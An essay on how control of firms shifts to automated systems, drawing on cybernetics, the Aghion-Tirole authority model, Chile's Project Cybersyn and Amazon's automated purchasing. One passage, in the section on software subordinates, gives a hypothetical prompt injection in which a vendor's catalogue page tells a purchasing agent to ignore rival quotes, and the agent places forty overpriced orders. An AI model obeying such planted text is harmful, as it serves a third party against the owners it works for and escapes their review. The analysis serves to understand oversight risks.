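# Cybernetic control of enterprises and the gradual handover of organizational decisions to automation

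## What it means to control a firm, and how control can move without a formal change

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations. Its central idea is feedback control, which means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Firms have long used clerks and ledgers to control stock, cash and output in a similar way, and in the 1950s economists and engineers began to analyze the practice mathematically. Herbert Simon's *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (1952) applied the theory of self-correcting machines to factory production. *Application of Discrete Variable Servo Theory to Inventory Control*, another early paper, used the same theory to derive a reordering rule that minimizes swings in stock.

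Software now runs loops of this kind beyond stockrooms. It sets prices and fares, assigns jobs, scores workers and recommends dismissals, and a few companies have let language models manage shops. In nearly all of these firms a person or board keeps the formal right to decide, but that right does not guarantee control. The people who designed or own the system may have more influence over the outcome than the person who can overrule it, and some outcomes occur without anyone choosing them.

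### A feedback loop in a stockroom

Suppose a shop sells 20 boxes of printer paper a day and its owner wants 100 on the shelf. In this control loop, a count every evening is the sensor and 100 is the target. A rule turns the gap between the count and the target into an order, and sending the order is the action. The supplier adds a delay, since an order sent on Monday evening arrives on Thursday morning. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a textbook on control engineering, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation, and warns that feedback can itself cause instability.

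In this shop, the delivery delay is enough to make stock swing above and below its target. Suppose the shop orders 20 boxes each evening to replace the day's sales, plus whatever the shelf lacks. A busy Monday leaves 70 boxes, 30 short of the target, so the shop orders 50. On Tuesday and Wednesday the shelf is still 30 short because Monday's order is on a truck, so the shop orders another 50 each evening. All three orders arrive, and by Saturday the shop holds 160 boxes. It orders nothing from Friday through the next Tuesday, and by the second Friday the stock has fallen to 60.

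Sterman's *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (2015) corrects this with a rule to order enough to cover expected sales and close the gap between actual and desired stock, while counting goods already on their way. If the shop counts the boxes on the truck, it orders the missing 30 only once, and the shelf is back at 100 on Thursday. Sterman argues that stocks and delays make fluctuations grow as they pass from customers up to suppliers, but that the repeated overshooting comes from the rules of thumb people use to order. In American data since 1950, growth in the output of materials varied about 50% more than growth in the output of consumer goods.

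The owner chose 100 boxes, but the shop ended up with 160, a number nobody chose, because whoever wrote the rule forgot the truck. Had the rule worked, the owner would have had strong control over the stock. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. He also noticed that a good regulator stops information about disturbances from getting through, so people in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell that the weather outside has turned hot. Similarly, an owner whose shelf always holds 100 boxes cannot tell from the shelf that a supplier has been failing for months.

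### Requisite variety and the pressure to delegate

Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. He derived it from a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. No outcome may appear twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes.

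Suppose a table has 12 rows, one for each kind of disturbance (a late truck, a rival's sale, a burst pipe and so on), and three columns, one for each possible response. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so the regulator can produce it for at most three of the 12 disturbances. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator needs at least 12 responses. When variety is measured as a logarithm, the law is that the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. In bits, the minimum here is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes.

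Four is the minimum number of outcomes, and an unfavorable table can leave more. That minimum assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. If each response does so, the minimum drops to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary, calls this kind of passive protection buffering. A business can buffer itself by holding a large reserve of stock, so that many late deliveries no longer affect it.

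Nobody can list every disturbance that might hit a real company, so the law can't be used to calculate how many responses its managers need. It does show that they need more as the kinds of disturbance multiply. Ashby applied the law to dictators, arguing that however total Hitler's control of Germany looked, his own capacity to regulate the country was that of one man. The head of a firm with ten thousand products has a similar limit, so she must pay for bigger buffers, run a simpler business, or have other people or machines choose responses for her. The British management theorist Stafford Beer based his viable system model on the same law, and the model is a scheme for dividing that work among the levels of an organization. Ashby's regulator obeys whoever sets the target, but subordinates often have other ideas and usually know things their boss does not.

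### Formal authority and effective control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds an economic model around that difference in knowledge. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A person can have real authority without the right to decide.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike beforehand. At least one would turn out very badly, so a person who knows nothing about them prefers doing nothing to guessing. Both investigate, which takes effort. With probability E the boss learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the subordinate does. The subordinate then recommends a project, and the boss decides. If she is informed, she picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts the recommendation,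 because the subordinate's favorite still brings her a fraction α of what her own would have brought. If neither is informed, there is no project. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the subordinate is informed nine times in ten, and the boss becomes so busy that she goes from being informed six times in ten to once in ten.

| | Boss's choice prevails | Subordinate's choice prevails | No project |
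|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.6, e = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| E = 0.1, e = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The organization chart is the same in both rows. The boss may still overrule any decision, and no one has formally delegated authority. If anything, the table understates the shift, because it holds e fixed. In the full model, a subordinate who expects less interference has more to gain from investigating, so e rises as E falls.

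Aghion and Tirole name several things that lower E. One is overload, when a boss oversees too many activities to look into each. Another is urgency, because the shorter a product's useful life, the less time a boss will spend checking a proposal. A third is trust, and a boss who trusts her subordinate enough will not check at all.

The boss may not mind losing effective control. Suppose her favorite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's is worth 80. Her expected return, before subtracting her own effort, falls from 88.8 to 74.8 between the two rows. If she values the effort saved by investigating less at more than 14, she is better off knowing less. Aghion and Tirole also show that, in their model, a firm does best with a somewhat overloaded boss, because her workload makes it believable that she won't interfere. Losing effective control therefore doesn't prove that anyone made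 a mistake. But this calculation covers only the boss's return and leaves out customers or neighbors whom the project affects.

An outsider will find the shift in control hard to detect. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but they point out that a subordinate who knows his favorite project would be rejected may never propose it. A low count can therefore mean either that the boss has little power or that subordinates propose only what the boss will accept.

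### When the subordinate is software

The same arithmetic applies to software. It holds whenever a person has the right to overrule decisions but too little information to use that right, and someone overseeing a program that makes thousands of decisions an hour is in roughly that position.

The motives carry over less well. The subordinate in the 1997 model works harder when his boss leaves him alone. A reordering program does not, so the boss loses one reason for staying out of the way, though her time is as scarce as before. The problem of motivating effort shifts to the people who work with the machine. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the model with an AI that needs no incentive to work for the boss and a human employee who still needs a reason to investigate. The better the AI, the weaker that reason,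 and the employee may "fall asleep at the wheel". In their example with quadratic effort costs, an employee who wants exactly what the firm wants finds the right project every time when there is no AI. An AI that finds it half the time cuts his effort by half, and the firm ends up with the right project only 75 percent of the time: 0.5 from the AI, plus 0.5 × 0.5 from the employee when the AI finds nothing. The numbers depend on a convenient cost function, but the example shows how a firm can buy a useful machine and get worse decisions, and why its managers might sensibly prefer a less reliable one.

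The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model also has interests of his own, which is why his choices can hurt the boss. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own but still diverges from its owner's wishes. They imagine a purchasing program that reorders supplies when stock falls below a threshold, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The program complies and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. The written objective was incomplete, the program acted on a page the managers never read, and the managers could see the orders but not the steps behind them. Incentive pay, the usual way to align an employee with the owner, has no effect on the program,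 so the managers are left with review and hard limits on what it can do.

The claim about interests is plainly right for a simple reordering rule. It needs more caution for language models, because training can give a model priorities that its user never chose. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes "stacked delegation", in which a firm delegates judgment to a model whose limits the vendor has already set in training. The firm can write its own prompts and design its own workflow, but it cannot loosen those limits. Park compared Meta's Llama before and after this training, on business decisions with two options each. The trained version was much less able to switch its recommendation when circumstances justified it. Commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence that the vendor's training caused this is indirect, because outsiders have no untrained version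 to compare. In the terms of the 1997 model, the vendor is a third party that now influences α, the share of the boss's interests that the subordinate's choice serves.

### Approving, watching and setting goals

A firm can have a person oversee such a system in different ways. In the stockroom, a buyer might approve each order before it goes out. She might instead let the orders go out, watch them, and step in when something looks wrong. Or she might only set the goal, here the target of 100, and read a report at the end of the month. Her formal authority can be the same in all three cases.

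Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement close to the watching position, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can stop the project afterward, at a cost. She does so only when the damage exceeds that cost, so some choices she would have refused in advance now stand.

Someone who approves every decision sometimes has little control over any of them. A buyer with 480 orders to approve in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse as the conditions for meaningful review. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that whoever controls which options and evidence reach the approver can shape the decision without any right to make it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output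 without checking it enough, weakens approval further. So does any penalty for overriding the machine, such as Amazon's retail buyers have faced.

Deciding where to require human review is partly a question of cost. Darapaneni and colleagues compare the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, and assume that errors spread faster as more actions go unreviewed. In their illustration, if the harm is 0.8 times the cost of a review, the cheapest arrangement leaves about 8 percent of actions unreviewed. If the harm is greater than the cost of a review, the cheapest arrangement reviews every action. They concede that nobody has estimated these quantities, and a firm that cannot estimate them has little basis for choosing where to require approval.

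### Five questions about an automated firm

Five questions are a better guide than job titles to who controls a company that runs this way: who sets the target, who sets the rules and thresholds, who sees the data, who can intervene in time, and who answers for the result. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) has a similar list, which includes whose interests a system's decisions serve and who can challenge them. Those two questions bring in the workers and customers affected by the decisions.

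The target matters most when the system regulates well, for the reason Ashby gave, but the rule can matter more when it regulates badly, as with the 160 boxes. A vendor whom the owner has never met may have written that rule. Access to the data determines E and e, and therefore whether a right to overrule has any force. Even a well-informed person can be too late to use that right, because a monthly review of the purchasing program happens after forty orders have already been placed.

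The people who hold these powers need not be the ones held responsible. Park observes that managers stay accountable for decisions even when a vendor has narrowed their options. The law could try to assign blame to whoever has effective control. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for a similar rule, under which directors and parent companies would bear more liability when they oversee few activities, since they then have time to know what is going on. But under such a rule, the board of an automated firm could reduce its liability by handing over so many decisions that it could no longer follow them.

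## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971–1973: the design and what was used

By the end of 1971, Chile's government was an overloaded boss of the kind Aghion and Tirole describe. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had taken office a year earlier promising to nationalize the main industries constitutionally, but the takeovers soon went beyond the plan. The historian of technology Eden Medina writes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) that fewer than a quarter of the firms the state expropriated in the first year had been on its list, and that workers sometimes seized factories against the president's wishes. In *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015), she counts more than 150 enterprises in state hands by December, including 12 of the 20 largest companies in Chile. The government sent each newly nationalized firm a manager, called an interventor, and divided these posts equally among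 its coalition parties, regardless of what their members knew about running a factory.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency in charge of the takeovers. As a student he had worked for the Chilean team of Stafford Beer's consulting firm. In July 1971 he wrote to ask Beer how to apply management cybernetics to the new state sector. Beer replied that he would give up any of his existing contracts to take part, and he arrived in Santiago in November.

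Beer needed the president's support, so he went to the palace with an interpreter and explained his whole theory in one sitting. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, followed the biology easily. He insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the top level of his model, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). This story comes mostly from Beer. The remark could mean that the people would govern or that Allende would govern in their name, and Medina notes that Allende often equated the two.

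The team called the project Cybersyn, from *cybernetics* and *synergy*. It lasted until the military coup of 11 September 1973, in which Allende died.

### Five levels of control

Beer's viable system model divides control among five levels and keeps most problems from reaching the top one. He modeled it on the human nervous system, which regulates breathing and heartbeat without conscious attention.

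In a state enterprise with several textile mills, System 1 would be the mills, each running its daily work freely within limits that kept the enterprise stable. System 2 would pass production figures between the mills and upward. It would also settle conflicts, such as two workshops wanting the same raw materials (Vehlken, 2022, *Operative communication*). A director of operations, at System 3, would manage the enterprise from day to day. System 4 would watch the outside world and plan ahead, a job that most Chilean state enterprises assigned to no one. The interventor, at System 5, would set the general direction and the required output. Systems 4 and 5 would intervene in production only when the levels below could not solve a serious problem.

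Beer believed that the same five levels recur at every scale, in a plant and in the enterprise, industry and nation that contain it.

| Level | Task | In one enterprise | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Does the work | Individual plants | Sector committees, such as textiles |
| System 2 | Carries information and coordinates | Production figures passing between plants and managers | Telex network and computing center |
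| System 3 | Runs daily operations | Director of operations | General management |
| System 4 | Plans ahead | Development office | Operations room and economic simulator |
| System 5 | Sets the direction | Interventor | Senior management |

Both columns describe a plan. Medina cautions that the enterprise column does not match how the nationalized firms documented their management. The CORFO column is an idealized match between the model and the agency. Neither column puts the people at the top level. Herman Schwember, who worked on the project, later drew a version with a worker in both System 1 and System 5, but the team never built such an arrangement.

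### The four components

The team connected the factories to Santiago with telex machines, which send typed text over telephone lines or radio links, and called the network Cybernet. The state telecommunications company had 400 of the machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. This helped because Chile was running out of foreign currency and the United States was cutting off its credit.

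The Cyberstride software would run on a mainframe in the capital and search each day's production figures for signs of trouble. CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a simulator on which officials could test policies before adopting them. Ron Anderton, a British engineer, led most of the work on CHECO from England, using a programming tool from MIT.

The fourth component was an operations room, which Beer modeled on British war rooms of the Second World War. Seven chairs faced inward in a circle, with screens on the surrounding walls. Beer assumed that the men in the chairs could not type, so the designers put large buttons in the armrests instead of a keyboard, to remove what he called "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also argued that anyone could use such buttons, which would make the room suitable for workers' committees. Medina, however, concludes that the design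 reflected assumptions that state power would stay with men and that "worker" meant a factory worker, not a typist.

### From a factory reading to a warning

Engineers from CORFO and a state technology institute visited each plant, drew a flowchart of its production and chose the few quantities that mattered most. Medina puts the number at about five per plant in her 2006 article and at ten to twelve in her 2015 article. Typical quantities were raw materials, energy and the share of workers absent each day, which the designers used as a measure of "social unease".

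Beer did not want the raw figures, because a ton of cement and a bolt of cloth cannot be compared. He asked for three values of each quantity. Actuality is what the plant does today. Capability is what it could feasibly do today with the equipment, staff and supplies it has. Potentiality is what it could do if somebody removed the bottlenecks and made the worthwhile investments. Vehlken quotes Raúl Espejo, the project's director in Chile, on these three values as the basis of the indices. For a mill that wove 70 rolls of cloth today, could have woven 100 and might one day weave 125, they give three ratios:

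- productivity = actuality ÷ capability = 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70
- latency = capability ÷ potentiality = 100 ÷ 125 = 0.80
- performance = actuality ÷ potentiality = 70 ÷ 125 = 0.56

Performance is also productivity times latency, here 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so these two indices help diagnose poor performance. Low productivity means the mill is falling short of what it could do now, which is a matter for its managers. Low latency suggests a lack of investment, which is a matter for whoever controls the money.

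Of the three numbers, only the 70 is measured. The other two are judgments, and they determine who gets the blame. If the engineer had put the mill's capability at 80 rolls instead of 100, productivity would have been 0.875 and latency 0.64. Performance would still have been 0.56, but the same day's output would have made the managers look good and the planners look stingy. An interventor therefore had a reason to understate capability. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on the project's history, Shalizi observes that such a system depends on honest reporting, a problem he says is never discussed in Medina's 2011 book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. He suspects that it would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important.

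The program then checked whether a change in an index mattered, using a forecasting method that the statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens published in 1971. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an adaptation of her book, the software tried to classify a new figure as the start of a trend, a jump to a new level or a temporary anomaly. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a probability for each explanation and revises these probabilities as data arrive.

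In a simplified example with invented numbers, the mill's productivity has been hovering around 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and today it is 0.60. Ordinary variation almost never produces so large a drop. Leaving trends aside, either something went wrong for one day, such as a power cut, or the mill has fallen to a new level, perhaps because a loom broke and nobody has the spare part. Suppose that one-day upsets have outnumbered lasting shifts seven to three, and that both vary in size with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single reading of 0.60 fits both explanations about equally well, so the program assigns a probability of 70 percent to a one-day upset and 30 percent to a lasting drop. If the next reading is 0.69, the probability of a one-day upset rises above 99 percent, while a reading of 0.61 raises the probability of a lasting drop above 99 percent.

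The method prevents many false alarms. A hundred enterprises with ten indices each would send a thousand numbers a day, and a simpler rule that flagged the most unusual 1 percent would issue ten warnings every day even if nothing was wrong. But the method can take longer to detect a problem, because the program often needs a second day's figure to distinguish a brief fluctuation from a lasting problem.

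If the change looked real, Cyberstride issued a warning, which Beer called an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In his design, the warning went only to the interventor of the affected enterprise, who had a set period to deal with the problem as he saw fit. If the index was still out of range after that period, staff alerted the sector committee. If the committee could not solve the problem, it went to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting in the operations room, and finally to senior management.

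The length of that period determined how much autonomy a factory had. If it were zero, the center would hear of every problem at once. If it were very long, a shortage at one mill could close its customers before anyone outside knew. Beer thought that a well-chosen period would give an enterprise as much freedom as the whole system could bear, and he called choosing it "designing freedom". The engineers chose the period. Medina found that they also set nearly all the warning thresholds, although Beer had wanted workers to take part. The factory therefore had little say in what counted as an emergency, though it could respond to one in its own way.

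### What was running by 1973

The government's computing center had four mainframes and could spare only one for the project. The team began on the best of them, an IBM 360/50, but other users kept it so busy that results took more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a Burroughs machine with a shorter queue. Each firm could transmit data at most once a day, although Beer's early reports had promised real-time control, and the staff constantly had to remind managers to send it. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, recalls that data and reports were delayed by a few days, which the team called "almost real time".

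Cyberstride's warnings took a few days, which was too long for a factory manager. For example, if a loom failed on Monday, the mill might report the drop in output that evening. If the program needed Tuesday's figure to rule out a one-day upset, and processing took two days, the warning would arrive on Thursday, three days after the interventor first saw the broken loom. Shalizi calls Cyberstride a complete flop at its intended purpose of catching problems early, and adds that its slowness gave busy managers little reason to keep sending it data.

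Officials in Santiago had more to gain from the system than the factories did. Before the project, they had waited about six months for national economic statistics. From late 1972, CORFO staff condensed the incoming telexes into a daily report, with charts of production, transport and points of crisis, and carried it to the presidential palace by hand. The figures were several days old, but the government could use them to follow changes in production until September 1973. Late warnings often repeated what a factory already knew, but they could still inform its superiors. The delay therefore weakened the system and also made it more useful for central monitoring than for the local self-regulation that Beer had in mind.

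By May 1973 the project had taken in 26.7 percent of the nationalized industries, more than 100 enterprises that earned half of the sector's revenue. Medina takes these figures from Allende's message to Congress that month, and they cover firms that had joined "to some degree". The number with a working model in Cyberstride may have been much lower. Some managers cooperated for the free telex machine the team offered. At MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, an enthusiastic interventor had the plant's indices mapped, and employees used them to calculate bonuses and encourage collective output, but this work ended when he left.

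The other two components never came into use. The CHECO team tested its simulator on national statistics and got poor results, which it blamed on the age of the data. Shalizi finds no case in Medina's book of a decision-maker consulting the simulator.

The team finished a prototype of the operations room in December 1972. Photographs of it made the project famous, but the room never became operational and no computer supplied the data on its screens. Designers drew every chart by hand on cardboard, colored it and photographed it for a slide projector. Vehlken describes three data screens, each with five projectors that held 80 slides apiece, for a total capacity of 1,200 slides. When the figures changed, the designers had to draw new charts. Three days before the coup, Allende asked for the room to be moved to his palace. Shalizi, relying on Medina's book, thinks he wanted to be closer to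 the hub of the telex network, but Medina writes in her adaptation of the book that his reason is not clear.

Critics have also pointed out that the operations room had many ways of showing information but hardly any of sending out a decision. Espejo allows that this might be a fair criticism from someone who did not know the thinking behind the room, and blames the rush of the final months. Cybersyn did the measuring and some of the comparing in the feedback loop, while people took action by telephone and telex.

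### The strike of October 1972

The telex network proved useful in a crisis it was not designed for. In October 1972 an association of 40,000 independent truckers went on strike to protest plans for a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in, and food, fuel and raw materials stopped moving. Flores set up an emergency center at CORFO with 20 telex machines. The center exchanged about 2,000 messages a day with places along the length of the country, and used them to track which roads were open, where supplies were short and where to find trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 of those trucks while the 40,000 truckers were on strike.

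Silva and Flores both served the government, and nobody can say how it would have managed with telephones alone. Shalizi argues that the effort made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. He thinks the main advantage of telex over a phone call was the written record, and that telegrams would have worked too. He is probably right about the principles. But the telex machines were already in place, with operators who knew how to use them, and many of the machines would still have been in storage without Cybersyn.

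The Cyberstride software could detect a change only in the handful of quantities that an engineer had picked months earlier, and a blocked road was not among them. People using telex machines had far more variety, in Ashby's sense, because they could report anything. Recipients could act on a message within minutes.

The strike ended in a political bargain in which Allende took three senior officers of the armed forces into his cabinet and made other concessions to conservatives. Shalizi concludes from Medina's account that the network gave the government time and a stronger negotiating position, and Medina herself writes that it helped the government survive. Neither attributes these effects to the computer. Some later retellings go further and say that the network broke the strike.

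The project's success divided its two leaders. Allende made Flores minister of the economy, and in that job Flores saw that no information system would cure runaway inflation, hoarding or the loss of foreign credit. Beer, meanwhile, extended his plans from industry to the whole of government. One proposal was to put dials in a sample of Chilean homes so that people watching a politician's speech on television could show the authorities how pleased or displeased they were with it. By February 1973 Beer was writing that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed". When the truckers struck again that August, the government once more used the telex network to find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the vehicles that kept running. By the middle of the month 20 people had died.

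### How central staff bypassed the factory

In Beer's design, only the interventor was told of a problem until a set time had passed. The staff who ran the system did not follow this rule, though the two accounts of what they did instead differ slightly. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, told Medina in an interview for her 2006 article that his office received the enterprises' figures every afternoon, ran them through the mainframe and sent the results to the telex room at CORFO without notifying the interventors. According to a passage from the 2011 book that Shalizi quotes, the staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and Espejo's office "all at the same time".

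In the first version the factory received no warning from the computing center, and in the second it received one at the same time as its superiors. Practice may have changed over the months, or Benadof may have been describing only his own office's part in it. In both versions the interventor lost the time to fix a problem before anyone above him knew. Medina suggests in the book that one member of the telex room's staff could have undone this safeguard by walking a short distance.

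Neither passage describes an official using the early news to overrule a factory, so the bypass does not prove outright central command. It still mattered, because a manager who knows that CORFO has already seen a bad number will act with CORFO in mind even if nobody calls. The staff may have meant no harm. Results were already days old when they came off the mainframe, and keeping them from CORFO for several more days would have made them nearly useless in an economy facing one shortage after another.

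Medina's 2015 article describes the protected period more favorably, as a safeguard Beer built into the system so that the government could intervene only after a factory had failed to solve its problem in time. That describes the design accurately, but the two earlier accounts suggest that nothing in the equipment enforced this limit.

### Autonomy or central control

People were arguing about whom Cybersyn served before it was half built. Beer said it gave enterprises almost complete control over their own operations and let outsiders intervene only when there was serious trouble. The opposition magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that Allende's coalition was controlling them by computer. Abroad, *New Scientist* warned that if the project succeeded, Beer would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". The American computer expert Herb Grosch wrote to the magazine, calling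 the concept "beastly", but he did not believe that anyone could have built such a system in Chile in a few months.

Academic critics objected to the model itself. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) collects their arguments in order to answer them. John Adams, who heard Beer lecture in 1973, called the system "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny", because it would work for a slave and his master just as it does for a worker and a minister. Peter Checkland objected that the units Beer called autonomous had only as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole allowed, and that somebody at the top defined the whole. Werner Ulrich distinguished an organization that can keep itself stable from one whose members choose their own goals, and argued that Cybersyn offered Chilean workers only the first. In his view,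 it helped them produce more efficiently but gave them no way to debate the purpose of production.

Thomas replies that these critics conflate several separate conditions for freedom, which Beer's own writings implicitly recognize. He then applies a test from the philosopher Karl Popper and finds that Allende's government was not hostile to democracy. This defends the government that commissioned the system, but it does not answer Adams's objection that the system would work equally well for a worse one. Beer himself warned in April 1973 that if people dismantled the invention and used only some of its tools, these "could become instruments of oppression". That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa each invited him to build a similar system. After the coup, Chilean officers tried to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the operations room.

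Espejo still defends the project, but he values it for the viable system model rather than the technology. His later experience supports part of Beer's warning. In the 1980s a team in Uruguay adapted the forecasting software for the president's office, and Espejo complained to the team's leader that they had built an information system for executives and left out the balance of power between government and companies. He concedes that managers everywhere have found such systems easier to adopt than the model. He also criticizes the Chilean work for offering a technology for including people in policy but no method for doing so.

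Workers had very little to do with Cybersyn. The engineers were told to build the factory models with workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management, and most workers never learned that the system existed. Tomás Kohn, who modeled textile plants, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He said managers accepted the work insofar as it helped them manage in the traditional way. Beer had proposed that workers build the models themselves, since nobody knows a plant better than the people who spend their lives in it. Medina sees a risk in that proposal too, because a later government may need the workers less once their knowledge is in the software.

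Medina thinks the critics of the 1970s overstated the charge of surveillance, because a ministry that receives a dozen numbers a day from a factory cannot see most of what happens inside it. This is a convincing argument that the system gave the center less power than the opposition feared. The critics were closer to the truth in thinking that it favored central control. All the computing took place in Santiago, engineers set the thresholds, and when staff departed from the design, they did so in the center's favor.

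Shalizi also thinks Cybersyn's admirers overrate it. If Allende's government had survived and finished the work, he argues, Chile would have had a pioneering dashboard, a display that tracks indicators over time and raises an alert when one of them shifts. It could not have planned production, because it had no way to work out who should produce what or where a mill should find cotton when its supplier failed. Managers and officials still had to scramble for a solution when an alert came. *The Misadventures of Cybersyn*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, goes further and describes the project as "a masterful branding effort". That description is fair to the operations room but too harsh on the telex network. Work on Cybersyn lasted less than two years, under blockade and near civil war, and a longer trial might have gone better or worse.

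People still made the decisions during those two years. Cyberstride flagged numbers that looked unusual, and an interventor or an official decided whether to find spare parts, shift supplies or do nothing. The software could influence them only by drawing their attention to one problem rather than another, which gave some power to the engineers who had chosen the indices and the limits. Managers could ignore the system, as MADEMSA's did after the person there who was enthusiastic about it left.

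The factory's protected time lasted only as long as central staff chose to follow the procedure. The project had a single mainframe, so every reading went through them before the interventor could see a result, and he depended on them to tell him first and to keep quiet afterward. Shalizi notes that the software would now run on a phone and that each factory manager could have his own detector. The warning would then appear inside the factory, and officials in the capital would have to ask the manager for it.

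## Amazon's retail buyers and the cost of overriding a system

Cyberstride could only warn a factory manager, who was free to ignore it. Amazon's purchasing software places the order itself, so a buyer who disagrees has to change it. Two journalists have described how Amazon automated its purchasing. Bloomberg's account, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), relies on current and former employees. Alex Kantrowitz's comes from his 2020 book *Always Day One*, excerpted in TheWrap as *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*.

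### From forecasts to orders

Amazon called its buyers vendor managers. The one who handled Tide worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed, negotiated the price and placed the orders. By 2011 Amazon's revenue had reached nearly $48 billion. Deepak Bhatia, who joined that year and later ran its supply chain software team, recalls in Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* that the groups managing stock were already under an "illusion of control". In Ashby's terms they lacked variety, because there were far more products than they had time to respond to.

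In 2012 Amazon's leaders began a project, nicknamed Yoda, to find out whether algorithms could do the forecasting, pricing and purchasing. Ralf Herbrich, the company's first director of machine learning, had his team test each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what the staff had achieved. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in volume but failed for products that sold only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million products to forecast.

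Amazon automated forecasting first, but only as advice. Vendor managers saw a predicted quantity for each region in their ordering tools and still made the ordering decisions. Amazon then tested automated ordering in randomized trials that ran for several months, with algorithms managing some media products and staff managing others as before. Staff could overrule the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time. Around 2014 executives switched whole categories to full automation, although someone at the meeting predicted that "all hell will break loose". According to Amazon Science, products were then in stock more often and costs fell, but it gives no figures. Kantrowitz dates the main change to 2015, when Project Yoda became Hands off the Wheel. Different categories probably switched at different times.

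Amazon took the small number of overrides as a sign that the trial had gone well, and it may have been right. But buyers also rarely override a system when they lack the time or information to disagree with it, an ambiguity that Aghion and Tirole pointed out.

Amazon next automated negotiations with its suppliers. Until about 2016, a company that wanted a "lightning deal", a short sale that Amazon promotes on its site, called its vendor manager at Amazon. After that, it logged into a portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the offer and how many units it would buy. Bloomberg reported that the new process involved no small talk or give and take.

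Buyers also competed with Amazon's marketplace, where outside merchants list and price their own goods. In 2015 the marketplace overtook the retail team in the value of goods sold. Its operating margin was about 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for retail. At annual sales meetings, a retail team of 15 might see one person from the marketplace side report faster growth. Amazon therefore had a reason to cut retail labor even if the buyers were good at their jobs.

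### What it cost a buyer to disagree

At first, overriding the system was easy. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, she could raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm could not have predicted. As the forecasts improved, Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes. Employees told Bloomberg that anyone who overrode the system had to justify doing so, and that the push to automate made them reluctant to try. Kantrowitz adds that senior executives set high targets for the share of retail staff's actions to be done without human involvement. Some manual changes needed approval from a category manager, whom he describes as a kind of chief executive for that category.

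These rules left buyers with a formal right to intervene but discouraged them from using it. When a team has a goal for the share of decisions it leaves untouched, a good override counts against it as much as a bad one. Suppose a buyer is fairly sure that an order is 200 units short. If she increases it and is right, Amazon earns the extra profit. Either way, she has spent part of her day writing a justification and moved her team further from its goal, and if she is wrong, the mistake is attributed to her. She may sensibly let the order go even when Amazon would be better off if she changed it.

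Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that deciding what to order for a big holiday had been a large part of her work and that management was slowly taking it away. But she told Bloomberg that the company's new approach was "a better model."

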